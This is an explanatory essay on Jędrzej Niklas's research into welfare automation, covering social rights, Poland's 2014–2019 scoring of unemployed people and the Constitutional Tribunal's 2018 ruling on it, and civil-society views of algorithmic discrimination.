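# Jędrzej Niklas on welfare automation, algorithmic profiling and EU AI governance

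## Who is Jędrzej Niklas, and why judge AI by social rights?

Jędrzej Niklas is a Polish legal scholar who studies how public authorities use data and computer systems, especially in welfare, and how this affects the people who depend on those authorities. He has written about the scoring of unemployed people in Polish job centres, how European civil society groups understand discrimination by algorithms, and the European Union's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Lawyers and campaigners usually check such systems for privacy breaches, bias and unfair procedure. Much of his work rests on the claim that they should also check whether people still get the money, treatment or help they need. He takes the standard for that check from social rights, a neglected part of human rights law.

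### From data protection to welfare

From 2011 to 2017, according to Cardiff University, Niklas was a legal and policy specialist at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Warsaw organisation that campaigns on surveillance and the use of personal data. He worked on data protection, the surveillance of vulnerable groups and automated decision-making, which means using a computer system to make, or largely settle, a decision about a person. In the same years he took a postgraduate course in healthcare studies and wrote a doctorate in international law at the University of Warsaw, which he finished in 2017. His thesis compared how international human rights bodies handle the right to health, which is a right to receive something from the state.

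He then moved into research. In 2017 and 2018 he worked at the London School of Economics (LSE) on the project "Justice, Equity and Technology", studying how European campaigners for equality and human rights approach "hi-tech" discrimination. He next spent a year at Leeds, where he worked on diversity data in the games industry. In February 2020 he joined DATAJUSTICE at Cardiff, a project led by the media scholar Lina Dencik and funded by the European Research Council. The project was based at the Data Justice Lab, which studies how institutions use data, and how people can respond to the harm, from the standpoint of social justice.

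Niklas has since moved to the Polish Academy of Sciences, where he studies how data technologies change the way the Polish state runs its forests, according to the *DATAFORESTS* page of PASIFIC, the academy's fellowship programme. The new subject is close to his earlier work. His handbook chapter on welfare technologies, *Human Rights-Based Approach to AI and Algorithms* (2020), follows the political theorist Langdon Winner in holding that technical devices have political qualities and are far from neutral. Niklas makes the same point about conservation on the LSE's media blog: tools against the illegal wildlife trade often monitor poachers but not the rest of the supply chain, and that focus is someone's choice. He has also continued to work on EU policy. *Data justice in the "twin objective" of market and risk* (Niklas and Dencik, 2024) traces how discrimination became a mainstream topic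 in that policy.

### Social rights and civil rights

Social rights, also called socio-economic rights, include the rights to social security, health care, education, work and fair working conditions. They usually require the state to provide or fund something, whereas civil rights, such as freedom of religion or the right to privacy, mostly require the state not to interfere.

The classic account comes from the British sociologist T. H. Marshall, who in 1950 divided citizenship into civil, political and social parts. Niklas and Dencik (2021) take their definition from him in *What rights matter?*. For Marshall, social citizenship includes a full share in the way of life that a society considers normal. It also includes a right to an income "not proportionate to the market value of the claimant", so someone whose labour has no market value still has a claim to an income. Niklas and Dencik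 connect this with public services, universal social protection and measures that redistribute wealth, such as a minimum income or progressive taxation.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 covers both civil and political rights and economic, social and cultural rights, including a right to social security in Article 22. Later treaties split the two groups into separate international covenants. Niklas and Dencik write that civil rights then came to dominate, until "human rights" often meant only civil rights.

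Civil and social rights overlap, although separate treaties cover them. In some countries, constitutional practice uses the right to life, a civil right, to protect access to medicines. Social rights, in turn, give the state several duties, including non-discrimination and procedural standards, although Niklas and Dencik read the case law as making the provision of services and benefits the main one. A lawyer who relies on social rights therefore still asks about procedure, but also asks whether the state has made those services and benefits available.

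### The digital welfare state

Philip Alston, then the United Nations rapporteur on extreme poverty, also saw this gap. His report to the General Assembly, *Extreme poverty and human rights* (Alston, 2019), examines the "digital welfare state", meaning countries where digital data and technologies increasingly drive social protection, and where governments use them to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". The report covers the stages at which a claimant may meet such a system: proof of identity, the eligibility check, the calculation and payment of the benefit, fraud detection, the scoring of risk or need, and communication between office and claimant. India's Aadhaar, an identity system with fingerprints and iris scans, covers more than 1.2 billion people, who need it to receive benefits and subsidies. In Australia, an automated government data-matching system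 sent out vast numbers of debt notices, with very high error rates.

Alston mainly objects to the policies that tend to accompany the software. He writes that governments often digitised welfare while cutting its budget, narrowing eligibility and stiffening sanctions. He also sees a reversal of accountability. A state that treats social security as a right must answer to its citizens for an adequate standard of living. In the digital welfare state, citizens are more often applicants who must convince the office that they deserve help, and must frequently do so online. In the United Kingdom in 2019, 11.9 million people, 22 per cent of the population, lacked the digital skills needed for day-to-day life.

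The report draws on published case studies and some 60 submissions from governments, civil society organisations and academics. These are good evidence that these things happen in many places, but weaker evidence of how often they happen, or of whether computers caused the cuts or were just introduced at the same time. Alston's explanation for why so few people had looked is believable: welfare specialists saw the technology as separate from policy, while the human rights lawyers who cared about technology were busy with surveillance, privacy and discriminatory algorithms.

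The Cardiff researchers called the wider view data justice, which means judging the collection and use of data by its effects on social justice, not only on privacy. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022), in *Data justice*, explain it partly as a reaction to the debate after 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents on mass surveillance by intelligence agencies. That debate set security against privacy and encouraged the idea that data collection affects everyone equally. In their view, the burden falls overwhelmingly on poor and marginalised people. They acknowledge that scholars still disagree about what people can claim in the name of data justice, who can claim it and which institution should decide. Social rights define fairly clearly what people can claim, namely a benefit, a school place or medical treatment, and this probably explains some of their appeal to Niklas.

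### The "material end"

Niklas makes this argument most briefly in *The right to social security* (2020), a Human Rights Day piece for the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports court cases on digital rights in Europe. Niklas starts from the post-war promise behind Article 22 that societies should do whatever they can to meet everyone's basic needs. In practice, this meant cash benefits and other support in unemployment, illness, old age and parenthood. Welfare offices now use algorithms to predict social risks, check who qualifies, calculate payments and look for fraud. Niklas writes that these systems often produce flawed results and make it harder for people to contest unfair decisions. They also frequently come with austerity and punitive welfare rules, and they give technology companies influence over public decisions.

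The usual legal responses, data protection and due process, deal with consent, control over how an office processes information, and the chance to appeal. These are procedural safeguards, or rules about how an office makes a decision, and an office can follow all of them and still leave a person without support. The right to social security focuses on the loss itself, such as a smaller benefit or the end of help for someone who falls ill or loses a job. Niklas concludes that social rights therefore supply the "material end" that thinking about digital rights otherwise lacks.

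An invented case shows the difference. Ewa is 58, has a damaged spine, and lives on a disability supplement of €700 a month, of which €420 goes on rent. A new law cuts the supplement to €450 for anyone whose "need score" is below 40. A computer calculates the score from medical and household records. Ewa's records are correct, and she scores 38. Her decision letter lists every factor and its weight. A caseworker reviews the file and finds no mistake. When Ewa appeals, a tribunal hears her within two weeks and finds no mistake either, so she is left with €30 a month after rent.

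Ewa knew what data the office held, she could see how it had arrived at 38, and two sets of people looked at the result. The appeal could not help her, because it tested whether the office had applied the rule correctly, and the office had. An expert on discrimination would ask whether the score treats some groups worse than others. Suppose it does not. A lawyer who starts from the right to social security would still object that nobody can live on €30. That complaint is against the cut-off at 40 and the sum of €450, which parliament chose, and more accurate software would only apply them more reliably.

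The case is simplified. Many of the Australian debt notices were wrong, and a quick, competent appeal would have saved the people who received them real money. Niklas does not want to give up such protections. In a post on EU policy, he suggests that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, could work as "subsidiary legislation" for social rights, because it protects interests such as transparency and procedural fairness that benefit claimants also need. He adds that this would take new interpretations of the law and data protection authorities willing to play an active part.

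A more serious gap in the 2020 essay is that it never defines how much support is enough. An earlier short paper, *Conceptualizing Socio-Economic Rights in the Discussion on Artificial Intelligence* (Niklas, 2020), is more ambitious. It proposes using the principles, concepts and methods of socio-economic rights to assess automated welfare systems and even to guide the people who build them. Some of the necessary content already exists. Citing the UN committee on these rights, Alston describes the right to social security as a right to obtain and keep benefits, in cash or in kind, without discrimination. That definition is enough to condemn an online-only claims process that shuts out people who cannot use a computer, but a judge could not use it to decide whether Ewa should get €550 or €650.

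### Objections to social rights

Ewa's supplement illustrates why critics call social rights vague. Niklas and Dencik acknowledge this ambiguity and two other common criticisms. The first is that social rights are expensive because the state has to intervene and spend money, which may also limit private property or economic freedom. By contrast, the state can respect freedom of religion largely by not interfering, though courts and police cost money too. The second is that social rights are hard to enforce in court. A judge can order an official to stop reading someone's letters, but ordering parliament to raise a supplement would mean taking control of part of the budget.

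Niklas and Dencik rely on two legal scholars, Alicia Ely Yamin and Amy Kapczynski, rather than rebutting these complaints one by one. Both scholars see much of the value of social rights as political. Yamin argues that these rights bring new arguments into disputes over budgets and the design of institutions, and change the standing of people who receive benefits or use public health care. This change in standing would reverse the shift Alston describes, in which rights holders became applicants. Kapczynski sees social rights as a way for people to lay claim to public powers and infrastructure, and to rebuild markets that work badly. On this view, the expense of social rights is not a flaw, because they are meant to move resources.

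This is a decent answer on cost, but a weaker one on the courts. Niklas and Dencik say that their study treats rights more as part of political discourse than as law, which is reasonable for research on a policy debate. Ewa, however, needs someone who can order the office to pay. The practice of protecting access to medicines through the right to life suggests that the law sometimes gives someone that power, at least where a life is at stake.

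A further difficulty is that governments can invoke social rights too. The 2020 essay does not address this, although it mentions Aadhaar among its examples. In 2018 the Supreme Court of India weighed the right to privacy against the right to social security and upheld Aadhaar, with some caveats. Alston recounts that the court found ensuring benefits reached the right people to be a legitimate aim, and registering biometric data to be a minimal intrusion. The right to social security therefore helped justify a database that privacy campaigners wanted to stop. Niklas and Dencik do note in general terms that rights can conflict, but a theory that considers only whether people receive food does little for welfare claimants who must give their fingerprints to get it.

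The historian Samuel Moyn worries instead that rights alone may not address taxation, redistribution and the control of infrastructure and public money. Niklas and Dencik accept this concern, and conclude that anyone who wants more equality may have to confront institutions and economic power in ways that rights-based approaches do not easily capture. For Ewa, that would mean an argument about the taxes that pay for her supplement, and neither the tribunal nor a data protection authority has the power to settle it.

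## How did Poland score its unemployed, and why was the system scrapped?

Ewa's need score was invented, but Polish job centres did score unemployed people from May 2014 until 2019. A computer program sorted them into three categories, called assistance profiles, which determined the kinds of help each person could apply for. Sorting people by a computed score is called algorithmic profiling.

The labour ministry began work on the tool in 2012, when more than two million people were out of work. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that in 2011 fewer than 13 per cent of registered unemployed people received training, a subsidised job or similar support. The law gave priority to people at particular risk, but about 90 per cent of the unemployed fell into a priority group, so in practice clerks chose who got help. *What Makes an Ideal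 Unemployed Person* lists "creaming", or serving the better-skilled first, among the problems of the old system. The ministry presented a single formula as the way to make these choices uniform and the spending efficient.

### Twenty-four questions

The ministry did not publish the questionnaire or the clerks' handbook. The Constitutional Tribunal, which rules on whether Polish laws comply with the constitution, later described both in detail in its judgment, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018).

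The program first copied eight answers from the person's registration: age, sex, education, recent work experience, foreign languages, degree of disability, time out of work, and any earlier refusal of help. A clerk then recorded 16 more in an interview, on matters such as the journey to possible employers, ways of looking for work and reasons for registering. The person could answer freely, but the clerk had to match each reply to a fixed list on the screen. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article for the Berlin research institute HIIG, also gives a total of 24 but lists eight items from registration and 15 from the interview, which makes 23. The Tribunal's count of eight and 16 is correct.

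Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points. The first twelve questions measured distance from the labour market, meaning the obstacles between a person and a job. The last eleven measured readiness to work. Question 13, about what made it hard to take a job, counted towards both. The program added up the points, multiplied the sums by fixed coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs. A high total meant low "employment potential". The answers that raised the total most were low education, long unemployment, not looking for work on their own, and registering in order to claim social assistance.

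Marek, an invented claimant, left school early and has been out of work for three years. The program enters both facts before his interview, and both raise his distance score. The clerk then asks for his main reason for registering. Marek wants a job and also needs the public health insurance that comes with registration, but the form accepts only one reason. If the clerk ticks the insurance, Marek looks less ready to work, because Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the questionnaire's designers treated reliance on health care or benefits as a sign of low employability. Even a clerk who follows the instructions could move him into another profile by choosing one true answer over the other.

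| Assistance profile | Whom the ministry had in mind | Help available | Share of the unemployed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | People likely to find work | Job placement; training, vouchers or start-up money only in justified cases | 2% |
| II | People at a middling distance from work | Nearly all services, including training and subsidised employment | 65% |
| III | People far from work, or thought not to want it | Group counselling and workshops, outsourced services, special programmes, supported jobs | 33% |

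Niklas gave these shares in 2018. They fit the ministry's figures for the first two years, which were about 70 per cent of people in profile II, about 30 per cent in profile III and very few in profile I.

People with the most points were supposed to get the most intensive support, but the programmes reserved for them, in profile III, were hardly available, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes about a third of the unemployed as formally excluded from most active programmes. A high score could therefore cut people off from most of the help while marking them as most in need. If someone refused to take part, the office removed them from the register of unemployed people, and they lost the health insurance that came with registration.

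### How clerks used the score

Officially, the program only advised clerks, who could choose a different profile if they wrote a detailed justification. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that clerks did so in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. That figure probably understates their influence, because some clerks who wanted a different result chose different answers during the interview instead.

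According to Niklas's HIIG article, many clerks treated the computer's result as final, others used it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person hoped for. Practice also varied in the data Panoptykon collected from 35 job centres in 2015, which the Tribunal cites. Some offices changed profiles fairly often on the clerk's own initiative, while others almost never did, or did so only after a written request. Offices with similar numbers of unemployed people differed considerably, even though the tool was meant to make decisions uniform.

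In *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights*, a 2019 GISWatch country report on Poland, Niklas writes that 44 per cent of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work, according to an official evaluation. The Tribunal gives a fuller breakdown of a survey, probably the same one, run by the ministry that had built the tool. Almost 45 per cent of respondents thought that profiling did not help to direct assistance better, almost 35 per cent found it useful, and more than 20 per cent could not say. "Useless" is therefore a little stronger than what the staff seem to have answered, though critics still outnumbered supporters.

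### The 2015 report and the five lessons

Panoptykon published *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* in October 2015, while Niklas still worked there. He wrote it with the sociologist Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Panoptykon's Katarzyna Szymielewicz. According to a summary by Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), they used statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. They objected that people could not find out how the system judged them, and that its criteria, including disability, place of residence and "readiness" to work, led to discrimination. They asked the government to make the criteria fair and transparent, put them in generally applicable law instead of internal documents, reword those that relied on stereotypes, and let people appeal against their profile.

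The charge of opacity is easy to prove, since the ministry openly defended its secrecy, but discrimination is harder to prove. Giving disabled people extra points so that they receive extra help is not obviously unfair to them, and job centres can hardly ignore disability when they look for suitable work. The objection is much stronger when profile III means fewer options, because the same points then push disabled people or rural residents away from training. Finding out how often this happened would require comparing the profiles and later treatment of similar people with and without a disability. Niklas is suitably careful in his 2019 account, where he refers to "accusations" of discrimination against single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents.

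By January 2018, Niklas had turned the case into five lessons for public administration:

- Courts, regulators or special parliamentary commissions should supervise how officials and developers turn law into code, because the code can create new legal norms.
- People use a tool in ways its designers did not intend, so its real level of automation depends on practice in the office.
- Anyone whom such a system assesses should have a right to know the data, the logic and the result, and to get human intervention and an explanation.
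- Courts and human rights bodies must learn to work with algorithms and share their expertise. Independent bodies might also have to approve such systems in advance.
- Some decisions should not be automated at all, depending on how much discretion they need and what harm they could do.

The evidence from the job centres supports the second lesson most strongly. The last lesson is the least developed. Niklas names factors to weigh, such as discretion and the rule of law, but does not say whether any system for sorting the unemployed would fail the test or only Poland's did.

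### From secrecy to the Constitutional Tribunal

Panoptykon had been involved from the start. In January 2014 it sent the ministry comments on the draft regulation, in *Stanowisko Fundacji Panoptykon dotyczące projektu rozporządzenia o profilowaniu pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (Fundacja Panoptykon, 2014). That month, the data protection authority objected in parliament that the bill was too general. A deputy minister replied that the system would profile services, not people, and would use the same data that job centres already held. The Tribunal later found the claim about data only partly true, because most of the questions about readiness were new.

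Once the system was running, the ministry argued that publishing the questionnaire would let people learn the right answers. This was a real concern, though Niklas reports that people tried to game the system even without knowing the scoring rules. Panoptykon first obtained the questions, then went to court for the scoring rules. On 5 April 2016, the administrative court in Warsaw ruled in its favour (case II SAB/Wa 1012/15). The court treated the formula as public information because it affected the distribution of public services, and the ministry had to disclose how it scored the answers. Nearly all later research on the tool depends on this ruling.

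Two people challenged the consequences of profiling in the administrative court in Poznań. In 2015 a man complained that the clerk had fitted his replies to the options on the screen, and that the answers were "not mine but the employee's". He refused to cooperate further and lost his status as an unemployed person. The court, which had a recording of the interview, found that he had persistently obstructed the interview and upheld the decision. In 2016 a woman won her case against a job centre that had refused her a study grant. It had put her in profile III four months earlier, and that profile did not include such grants. The judges overturned the refusal and told the office to assess her needs as a whole, since profiling should not rest on a single standard questionnaire.

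Meanwhile the Ombudsman, Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights, had written to the minister twice. In December 2016 he asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the law, in *Wniosek Rzecznika Praw Obywatelskich* (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich). He approved of the aim of managing help for the unemployed more effectively and did not oppose profiling as such, but he objected to the lack of an appeal and to leaving the rules on personal data to a minister.

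### What the Tribunal decided

On 6 June 2018, the Tribunal unanimously upheld one of the Ombudsman's two challenges and rejected the other. According to the official English text, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed K 53/16* (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018), Article 34a(3c) of the employment act was "inconsistent with" the constitution. That provision let the minister decide by regulation how job centres set a profile. Article 33(2b), which required job centres to set a profile, was "consistent with" the constitution even though it gave people no separate appeal.

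The judges struck down the first provision for two reasons. Under the constitution, only a statute can oblige people to disclose information about themselves, and it must also set out how the authorities collect that information. The employment act did not list the data, or explain how answers became points or how anyone could correct them. The act also gave the minister almost no guidance beyond "increasing the chances of the unemployed person on the labour market". The judges pointed out that this phrase left unclear whether the minister might add questions about appearance, race or religion, which also affect a person's chances with many employers. Even the Sejm, the lower house that had passed the law, accepted that this provision was unconstitutional.

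On the appeal, the judges reasoned that a profile did not finally settle anyone's rights. It ruled out some forms of help but did not entitle anyone to the others. A person could challenge the profile later, once the office issued a formal decision, as the woman in Poznań had done. The judges admitted that these controls were flawed, but held that parliament could put speed and efficiency first. Their argument is persuasive for someone who applies for a grant and gets a written refusal. It is much less persuasive for someone who goes home without applying after a clerk explains that profile III does not include training, because that person has no decision to contest.

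One step in the court's argument is awkward for Niklas's wider thesis. The judges held that help from a job centre is not a constitutional right, so the state may protect it less strongly. The constitution requires the authorities to run programmes against unemployment, but it does not entitle any individual to a place on one. The unemployed do have a constitutional right to social security, though the judges said it has significant limits. The challenge succeeded on data protection and the division of power between parliament and ministers, while the weakness of the social right counted against the claimants. Niklas could fairly answer that this is the neglect he complains of. Even so, the case shows that procedural safeguards can sometimes defeat a system that social rights, as a court interprets them, would allow.

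In *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18* (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, 2018), issued the same day, the Tribunal told parliament and the minister about further defects that it could not rule on for formal reasons. The rules did not require explicit consent, even for data on disability, yet punished refusal with removal from the register. They set no limit on how long offices could keep the data and no procedure for seeing, correcting or deleting it. It was unclear whether an unemployed person could request a new profile. The law also did not specify whether the computer's result was binding, although fully automated decisions would have required extra protection under the GDPR.

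The Tribunal struck down only the minister's power to design the profiling procedure, not the duty to profile. It left that power in force for twelve months so that parliament could write a proper legal basis, and it left individual decisions intact. In the GISWatch report, Niklas overstates the ruling when he writes that the court found the bill which introduced profiling to be in breach of the constitution. He adds that the government therefore decided to stop using the system a year later.

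The government could therefore have repaired the system, but it withdrew it in 2019. The ruling was probably not the only reason. Officials had promised changes for years, and by January 2017 the press was already reporting an end to compulsory profiling. Because so many of its staff were unconvinced by the tool, the ministry had little reason to defend it once faced with a deadline.

### Who wrote the formula?

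Later research has mostly strengthened the criticism but corrected it in one respect. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd*, examined how the ministry built the tool and concluded that it failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable. The designers misapplied a psychometric model, the kind that measures a trait through a set of questions, and defined the trait badly. They also fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance instead of to the results of their analysis. This goes further than the 2015 complaint, because publishing the scoring rules and adding an appeal would have helped people correct wrong answers, but even correct answers would have produced a score with little meaning.

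Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur trace the assumptions to the ministry, which, according to an internal report, wanted the three profiles to come "as close as possible to a 20–60–20 ratio". Its statistician adjusted the formula on pilot data until it gave roughly that split. This is like setting the pass mark of an exam after seeing the results, so that a fifth of the class fails. Nobody estimated how likely people with a given score were to find work. In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15–70–15 without telling parliament or the public. According to its own documents, it expected the change to affect hundreds of thousands of people. The formula met neither target. Niklas reported that 2 per cent of people were in profile I and 33 per cent in profile III.

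The questionnaire also rewarded people for being willing to give up legal protection. When asked what they would do to improve their chances, they could offer to work without a contract. The handbook counted this as a sign of the right attitude, although the Polish Labour Code requires a written contract. Niklas's concern for social rights is more useful here than it was before the Tribunal, because a lawyer checking only for privacy or accuracy could easily miss this answer.

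Niklas's first lesson, about how developers translate law into code, needs correcting because there was hardly any law to translate. The ministry had a first version with scores in January 2013 and tested a later one in 24 job centres that summer. It finished the questionnaire in December, weeks before it published the draft regulation and months before parliament passed the act. Ministry officials and invited job-centre staff chose the questions and the first scores in discussion, and the statistician joined late, with a narrow task. Some participants saw the algorithm as a way around laws on social rights that they disliked but could not change. Niklas was right to ask for democratic control, but it should apply mainly to the officials in charge, not the programmers.

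These findings rest on internal documents and twelve interviews with people who took part, which are strong evidence of how the ministry made its choices. The findings are not fully independent of the original critique, because Sztandar-Sztanderska co-wrote the 2015 report, and Niklas belonged to the later research project and commented on a draft of the 2025 article. However, the targets and dates come from the ministry's own documents, so they do not depend on the researchers' views.

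Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur add that moving the list of data from the regulation into the act would not have closed the gap between law and code. That is true of the list alone, but the Tribunal asked for more, including statutory rules on how answers become points. If parliament met that standard and added the protections the GDPR requires, the judgment would not stop it from bringing scoring back, but its members would have to vote on the formula in public.

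## Does the harm come from the algorithm or from what surrounds it?

Poland's profiling tool had a badly made formula, and job centres used the tool to share out help that most unemployed people never received. Fixing the formula would not have added training places. In *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination* (2019), Seeta Peña Gangadharan, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, and Niklas argue more generally that people who study unfair algorithms pay too much attention to the technology and too little to the poverty, racism and politics around it.

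### The case against technical fixes

Gangadharan and Niklas dispute a view common among computer scientists, that algorithms discriminate because of bad data or a bad model and engineers can solve the problem by fixing the data or the model. Their earlier report, *Between Antidiscrimination and Data* (2018), includes a typical case. St George's, a British medical school, screened applicants with a program modelled on past recruitment data, which reproduced the old bias against women and people with non-European names. An engineer might delete the names or add a "fairness constraint", such as a rule that the program must accept men and women at similar rates.

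Gangadharan and Niklas accept that this work fills a gap, because older research on discrimination rarely covers technology. But they complain that engineers rarely explain which of the many meanings of "fair" they have chosen, or why. A school that equates fairness with identical treatment might just remove the applicants' names. If it wanted to make up for past exclusion, it would have to recruit differently and change how its staff regard applicants, which no setting in the program can do. They also point out that discrimination often affects the same groups even as its methods change. If the school had scrapped its program, the same applicants would have faced human selectors like those whose bias the program had copied.

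In 2019, Gangadharan and Niklas extended part of this criticism to data justice, the approach of the lab that Niklas joined a year later. Data justice scholars take a wider view of society, but Gangadharan and Niklas thought these scholars still put data at the centre.

### Fraser's theory of abnormal justice

They turn instead to the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, whose theory of "abnormal justice" concerns times when people disagree even about what counts as an injustice. Fraser describes three kinds of injustice. Maldistribution is economic and means that some people get too little money or too few services. Misrecognition is disrespect for a social group, and misrepresentation is exclusion from political decisions. Each can prevent "participatory parity", her term for people taking part in society on equal terms.

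These injustices reinforce one another. Suppose a Romani girl attends a poorly funded special school because officials assume that Romani children learn slowly, and her parents have no say in school policy. More money would improve her lessons, but officials could keep the assumption and go on sending other children there. A computer that allocated the places would speed this up, but it would not have caused it. Gangadharan and Niklas therefore treat technology as assisting injustice and existing alongside it.

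They use Fraser a little loosely, matching the three injustices to the "what", "who" and "how" of justice. Dencik (2025), in *‘Rescuing’ data justice?*, keeps Fraser's questions separate: what people are claiming, whom the claim covers, and which procedure should settle it. The distinction matters for migrants, because a welfare system may treat them politely and still not count them among the people it owes anything.

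### What the campaigners said

To find out whether anyone already thinks about technology in this way, Gangadharan and Niklas interviewed 30 people from 28 European civil society organisations between August 2017 and March 2018. Nine of the organisations worked for particular groups, such as Roma, migrants or LGBTQ people. Eight covered human rights in general, seven digital or consumer rights, and four poverty. The four people in the pilot interviews did not understand or identify with terms such as "algorithmic discrimination", so the researchers asked about technology, data and discrimination in general before asking about automated systems. They then used thematic analysis to code the answers and group them into seven themes.

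Few interviewees said much about algorithms, but many talked about simpler databases. In 2013, Swedish newspapers revealed that police in the Skåne region kept a register of more than 4,000 people of Romani origin, including 1,000 children. The state offered each of them 5,000 kronor for the misuse of their data, but nothing for the ethnic discrimination, which many Roma considered the more serious wrong. Civil Rights Defenders, one of the organisations in the study, went to court over both the data misuse and the discrimination. Better data would not have made the register acceptable, because the police had picked people by ethnicity.

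Other problems had technical solutions. Swedish identity numbers include a marker for gender, so people who change their legal gender get a new number and may lose access to their customer records or health history. In Poland, an online nursery form rejected migrant children who had no national identity number. Interviewees wanted better systems in both cases, although they traced the problems to older attitudes about who belongs.

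Groups that worked with marginalised people usually explained discrimination by racism, colonial history, conservative values or austerity. Gangadharan and Niklas write that these groups "see through" technology to the institutions behind it. One anti-poverty campaigner said that staff in employment services had already "behaved kind of like computers", since a person either fitted their boxes or did not. Digital and consumer rights groups talked more about process, such as transparency and data protection rules, and mostly presented the harm as the same for everyone. One of their interviewees said "we don't feel that we have a mandate to speak out against racism", because privacy could win support across party lines whereas fighting discrimination was a progressive cause.

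The two sides sometimes disagree about collecting data on minorities. According to Gangadharan and Niklas, more than a third of the organisations connected discrimination with a lack of such data, which they needed to prove unequal treatment. One interviewee had visited special schools where about 90 per cent of the pupils were obviously Romani, but the director said the school was not allowed to count them. Digital rights groups were warier of collecting more data, and even some who supported it feared that the police would misuse it.

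### What 30 interviews can establish

These interviews are good evidence of how campaigners reason and what divides them, but not of how common each view is, because the researchers looked for variety and followed up contacts instead of drawing a random sample. The study included only seven digital and consumer groups, so a few different interviewees could have changed the findings considerably. It included no groups from southern Europe, though Gangadharan and Niklas doubt that this affected the results much. They also acknowledge that they spoke to professional organisations, not social movements, which may be why hardly anyone raised exclusion from politics.

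A bigger difficulty is that the 2018 report and the 2019 article interpret the same interviews differently. According to the report, many organisations know little about automated systems and want training. The article treats their lack of interest in algorithms as a sign of insight. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a campaigner who has never come across a scoring system can sound much like one who has studied it and decided that other things matter more. Either way, the interviews show where campaigners think the harm comes from, which is weak evidence of its actual source.

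The report's recommendations fit the less flattering interpretation. Gangadharan and Niklas want privacy groups to learn about discrimination, and equality groups to learn about data protection and build technical skills. They suggest regular meetings between the two, joint investigations with journalists, and public discussion that starts with the effects on people instead of the details of algorithms. Funders could pay digital rights groups to work on discrimination, pay equality groups to work on technology, or support both, which the report calls a "pluralist approach". According to LSE, the research led to another initiative, the Justice, Equity and Technology Table.

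### Three Polish systems

Niklas's chapter on Poland in APC's *Global Information Society Watch 2019* (2019) allows a better test because it deals with actual systems. The volume's contents page lists him as the only author.

Since 2013, one of the systems, e-WUŚ, has checked before each medical visit whether the patient has public health insurance. Wrong or outdated records have caused thousands of mistakes. A patient who appears to be uninsured can still see a doctor by signing a statement and supplying proof, usually pay slips, within two weeks. In 2018 the Polish press reported that medical staff had refused to treat the sick daughter of a Romani migrant. The dispute escalated and the police intervened. Niklas says an error in e-WUŚ was the direct reason for the refusal, but he blames the incident on the staff's hostility towards Roma.

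The technical faults were the wrong result in this case and the system's general reliance on a national identity number that some legal migrants do not have. The institutional fault was that staff turned a child away even though a procedure existed for such errors. A correct record might well have got her treated. But about two million people in Poland had no public insurance, including undeclared workers, freelancers, migrants and homeless people. Even an accurate system would show them as uninsured, and covering them would take a new law. Niklas mentions an argument that running e-WUŚ costs more than insuring everyone, but gives no figures.

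The fraud database, the Central Base of Beneficiaries, lets a welfare office check whether an applicant already receives a similar benefit elsewhere. Staff can also search other databases for work history and tax records, and a mismatch may suggest fraud. GISWatch's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016), a chapter by Panoptykon, adds that the new central registers covered more than four million people, including claimants' relatives. The registers kept the data for ten years after a benefit ended.

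Niklas found no information about errors or harm caused by this system, so his account doesn't establish whether it had a serious technical fault. The institutional faults are much clearer. State auditors found that the databases had operated for more than a year without a legal basis. Official documents described fraud detection as a search for "non-compliance" without defining the term precisely, which would make an accusation hard to contest. Only 0.7 per cent of local offices reported that the tool was useful in practice. Yet the same data exchange saves claimants from collecting certificates from other offices, and most local offices use it for that. Officials could keep that service and drop the search for fraud without rewriting much code.

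The disability funding formula is a harder case for the view that harm comes from what surrounds the algorithm. A state fund uses it to divide money for rehabilitation and support among local governments, based on figures such as the number of disabled adults and children and the unemployment rate. The formula is not automated, and the law describes the calculation in detail. Disability organisations and local governments complained that the 2011 census and the administrative databases misrepresented the disabled population. As a result, some areas received too little money, and disabled children's education and support suffered most.

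Suppose, to simplify, that a fund divides 10 million złoty among counties purely by their number of disabled residents, and one county has 2,000 of the country's 10,000. It should receive 2 million złoty. If the census misses 500 of that county's disabled residents, it has 1,500 of a recorded 9,500 and receives about 1.58 million. The census error loses the county about 420,000 złoty, even though the formula was applied correctly.

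In 2018 civil society organisations won changes to the real formula, which sent more money to particular kinds of support. They had to write their proposals as mathematics, which they could do because the formula was public. Panoptykon, by contrast, had needed a court ruling to see how job centres scored people. Niklas concludes that campaigners must learn the technical language, although he also sees room for campaigns to abolish harmful systems. The 2018 victory was partial, because the problems with the census remained. The formula only divided a budget, so a campaign for a larger one would have needed different arguments.

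### What can an engineer do about racism?

An engineer at the Polish health fund might reply that she can correct a record but has no way to change society. A regulator can require tests for errors, but has no obvious power over "institutionalized oppression". Officials might even welcome such a broad diagnosis, because blaming society would leave no one in particular responsible for fixing the database.

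Gangadharan and Niklas answer that their approach "does not exclude or devalue" technical work. Their interviewees wanted anonymity for homeless people and identity systems that work for transgender people, and some used data protection law to expose discrimination. Gangadharan and Niklas also propose using data protection impact assessments to look for discriminatory harm, and borrowing measures from the right to health, such as whether services are available and accessible.

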